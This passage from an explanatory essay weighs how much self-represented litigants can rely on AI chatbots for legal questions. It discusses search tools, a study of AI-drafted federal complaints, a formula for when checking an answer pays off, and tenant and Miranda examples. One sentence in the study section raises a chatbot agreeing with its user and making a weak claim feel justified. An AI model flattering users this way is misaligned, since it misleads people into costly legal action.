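Lawyers make mistakes too, which is a good reason not to expect models to be perfect. They scored below the AI products in Vals AI's 2025 test, and government lawyers missed provisions in their own survey of unemployment law. But people who rely on a model's answer usually don't have a lawyer to consult instead. Lawyers are also accountable for their mistakes, since a client can complain to the bar or sue, while a chatbot user who loses a case over a wrong answer will usually bear the loss alone.

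#### Search tools have improved

Dahl and colleagues tested models that answered from memory, but free chatbots can now search the web, and every model on Legal Research Bench did far better with search tools. Tools for checking answers are also becoming cheaper. Hicks describes a free CourtListener page for looking up citations and a connector that lets several AI assistants search CourtListener's opinions. The Free Law Project, which runs CourtListener, is also building a free citator.

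These improvements weaken the argument more for court decisions than for other law. A tenant can't use a free citator to find out whether a town has its own ordinance. People also have to know that they need to check, and Liu and colleagues' account suggests that many self-represented litigants do not.

#### What studies of self-represented people have found

*The New Pro Se*, a May 2026 study of federal civil cases, compared complaints that showed signs of AI writing with those that did not. The first group looked more polished but did worse in court.

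The study offers several explanations. AI may add citations and formal language without strengthening the underlying case. It may also make filing so easy that people bring cases they would otherwise have dropped, some of them weak. A chatbot that tends to agree with its user could also make a weak claim feel justified.

These explanations have different implications for reliance. If AI mostly draws in weaker cases, the lower success rate is weak evidence of whether it harmed people with strong ones. The study cannot settle this because it did not compare similar people with similar claims who did and did not use a chatbot. It also covers only federal courts. The study does show that a professional-looking complaint is no evidence of a good case.

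The evidence supports a narrower version of Dahl and colleagues' argument. A model can help a person without a lawyer find out what kind of rule might apply, what its legal name is and where to look. It is least reliable on the exact local rule, which is often what the person needs in order to act.

### How much checking is worth it

Whether to check an answer depends on the stakes as well as the chance of error. A check is worth making when

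p × s × L > C

where p is the chance that the answer is wrong, s is the share of errors that the check would catch, L is the loss from acting on a wrong answer, and C is the cost of the check in money or time.

Suppose a tenant who sues too early would waste $200 in court fees. Reading the rule on an official website takes ten minutes, which the tenant values at $5, and would catch 80% of errors. The check is worth making if the chance that the model's answer is wrong is above 5 / (0.8 × 200), or about 3%. Models' error rates on local law are unknown, but are very unlikely to be that low when a model answers from memory.

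Suppose a lawyer would charge $150 to check an answer and would catch 95% of errors. With $200 at stake, that is worth paying only if the chance of error is above 150 / (0.95 × 200), or about 79%. With $10,000 at stake, the threshold drops to about 1.6%. These figures are invented, but they show why the same answer can be good enough for one person and not for another. This calculation does not apply to citations in court filings, which lawyers have a duty to verify whatever the stakes.

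### Four questions

The table applies this reasoning to four questions, starting with the best-known law.

| Question | What to use | What to check | When to consult a local lawyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did *Miranda v. Arizona* decide? | A model alone | Any quotation or page number, and later cases before relying on it in a dispute | If police want to question you or have already done so |
| How long does a landlord have to return a deposit in an Illinois town with no ordinance of its own? | Web search that reaches the Illinois General Assembly's site | That the town really has no ordinance, the date of the statute, and its exceptions | If the landlord relies on an exception or the sum is large |
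| Does an unpublished order in the other side's brief support their argument? | A legal database, or the court's own files | Whether the order is still in force, and the exact words | Before the deadline to reply |
| How long does an Evanston landlord have to return a deposit? | Web search for the city code, or a model with the ordinance pasted in | The section on the city's site, its effective date, and whether it covers the building | If the landlord disputes the facts or sues |

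A student or curious reader can rely on a model alone for the basic *Miranda* rule, that police must warn a suspect in custody before questioning, because thousands of texts explain it. For a suspect, however, the hard question is usually how the rule applies to a particular conversation, such as whether they were in custody. The answer depends on later cases and on details a model may not have, and a mistake could lead to a conviction. A suspect should speak to a defence lawyer, however good the model's answer is.

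In the case of the Illinois town, a model may know the state deadlines because the general rule is widely discussed, but its answer may predate the 2024 amendment on small buildings. People are most likely to skip checking whether the town has its own ordinance. A search that finds no ordinance is weak evidence that none exists, so it is worth calling the town clerk, who can usually answer the question for free.

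The unpublished order is the hardest to handle without paid tools. A model answering from memory will probably describe what such orders usually say, and web search may find nothing. A person without a subscription can look for the order on govinfo.gov or ask the court's clerk or the other side for a copy. An hour with a lawyer is most likely to be worth the money for this question, because a reply has a deadline and a court will rely on what it says.

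The Evanston question concerns the most obscure law of the four, but it is easier to check than the unpublished order because the city publishes its ordinance. The tenant with the stained carpet can ask a tool with web search for the city's rule, then open the section and confirm the deadline and that the rule covers a three-unit building. Since the deadline has passed, the tenant can write to the landlord now, citing the section, without paying a lawyer. If the landlord replies that the stain justifies keeping the money, a legal aid office or a lawyer who handles Evanston tenancies is a better guide than any of the tools.
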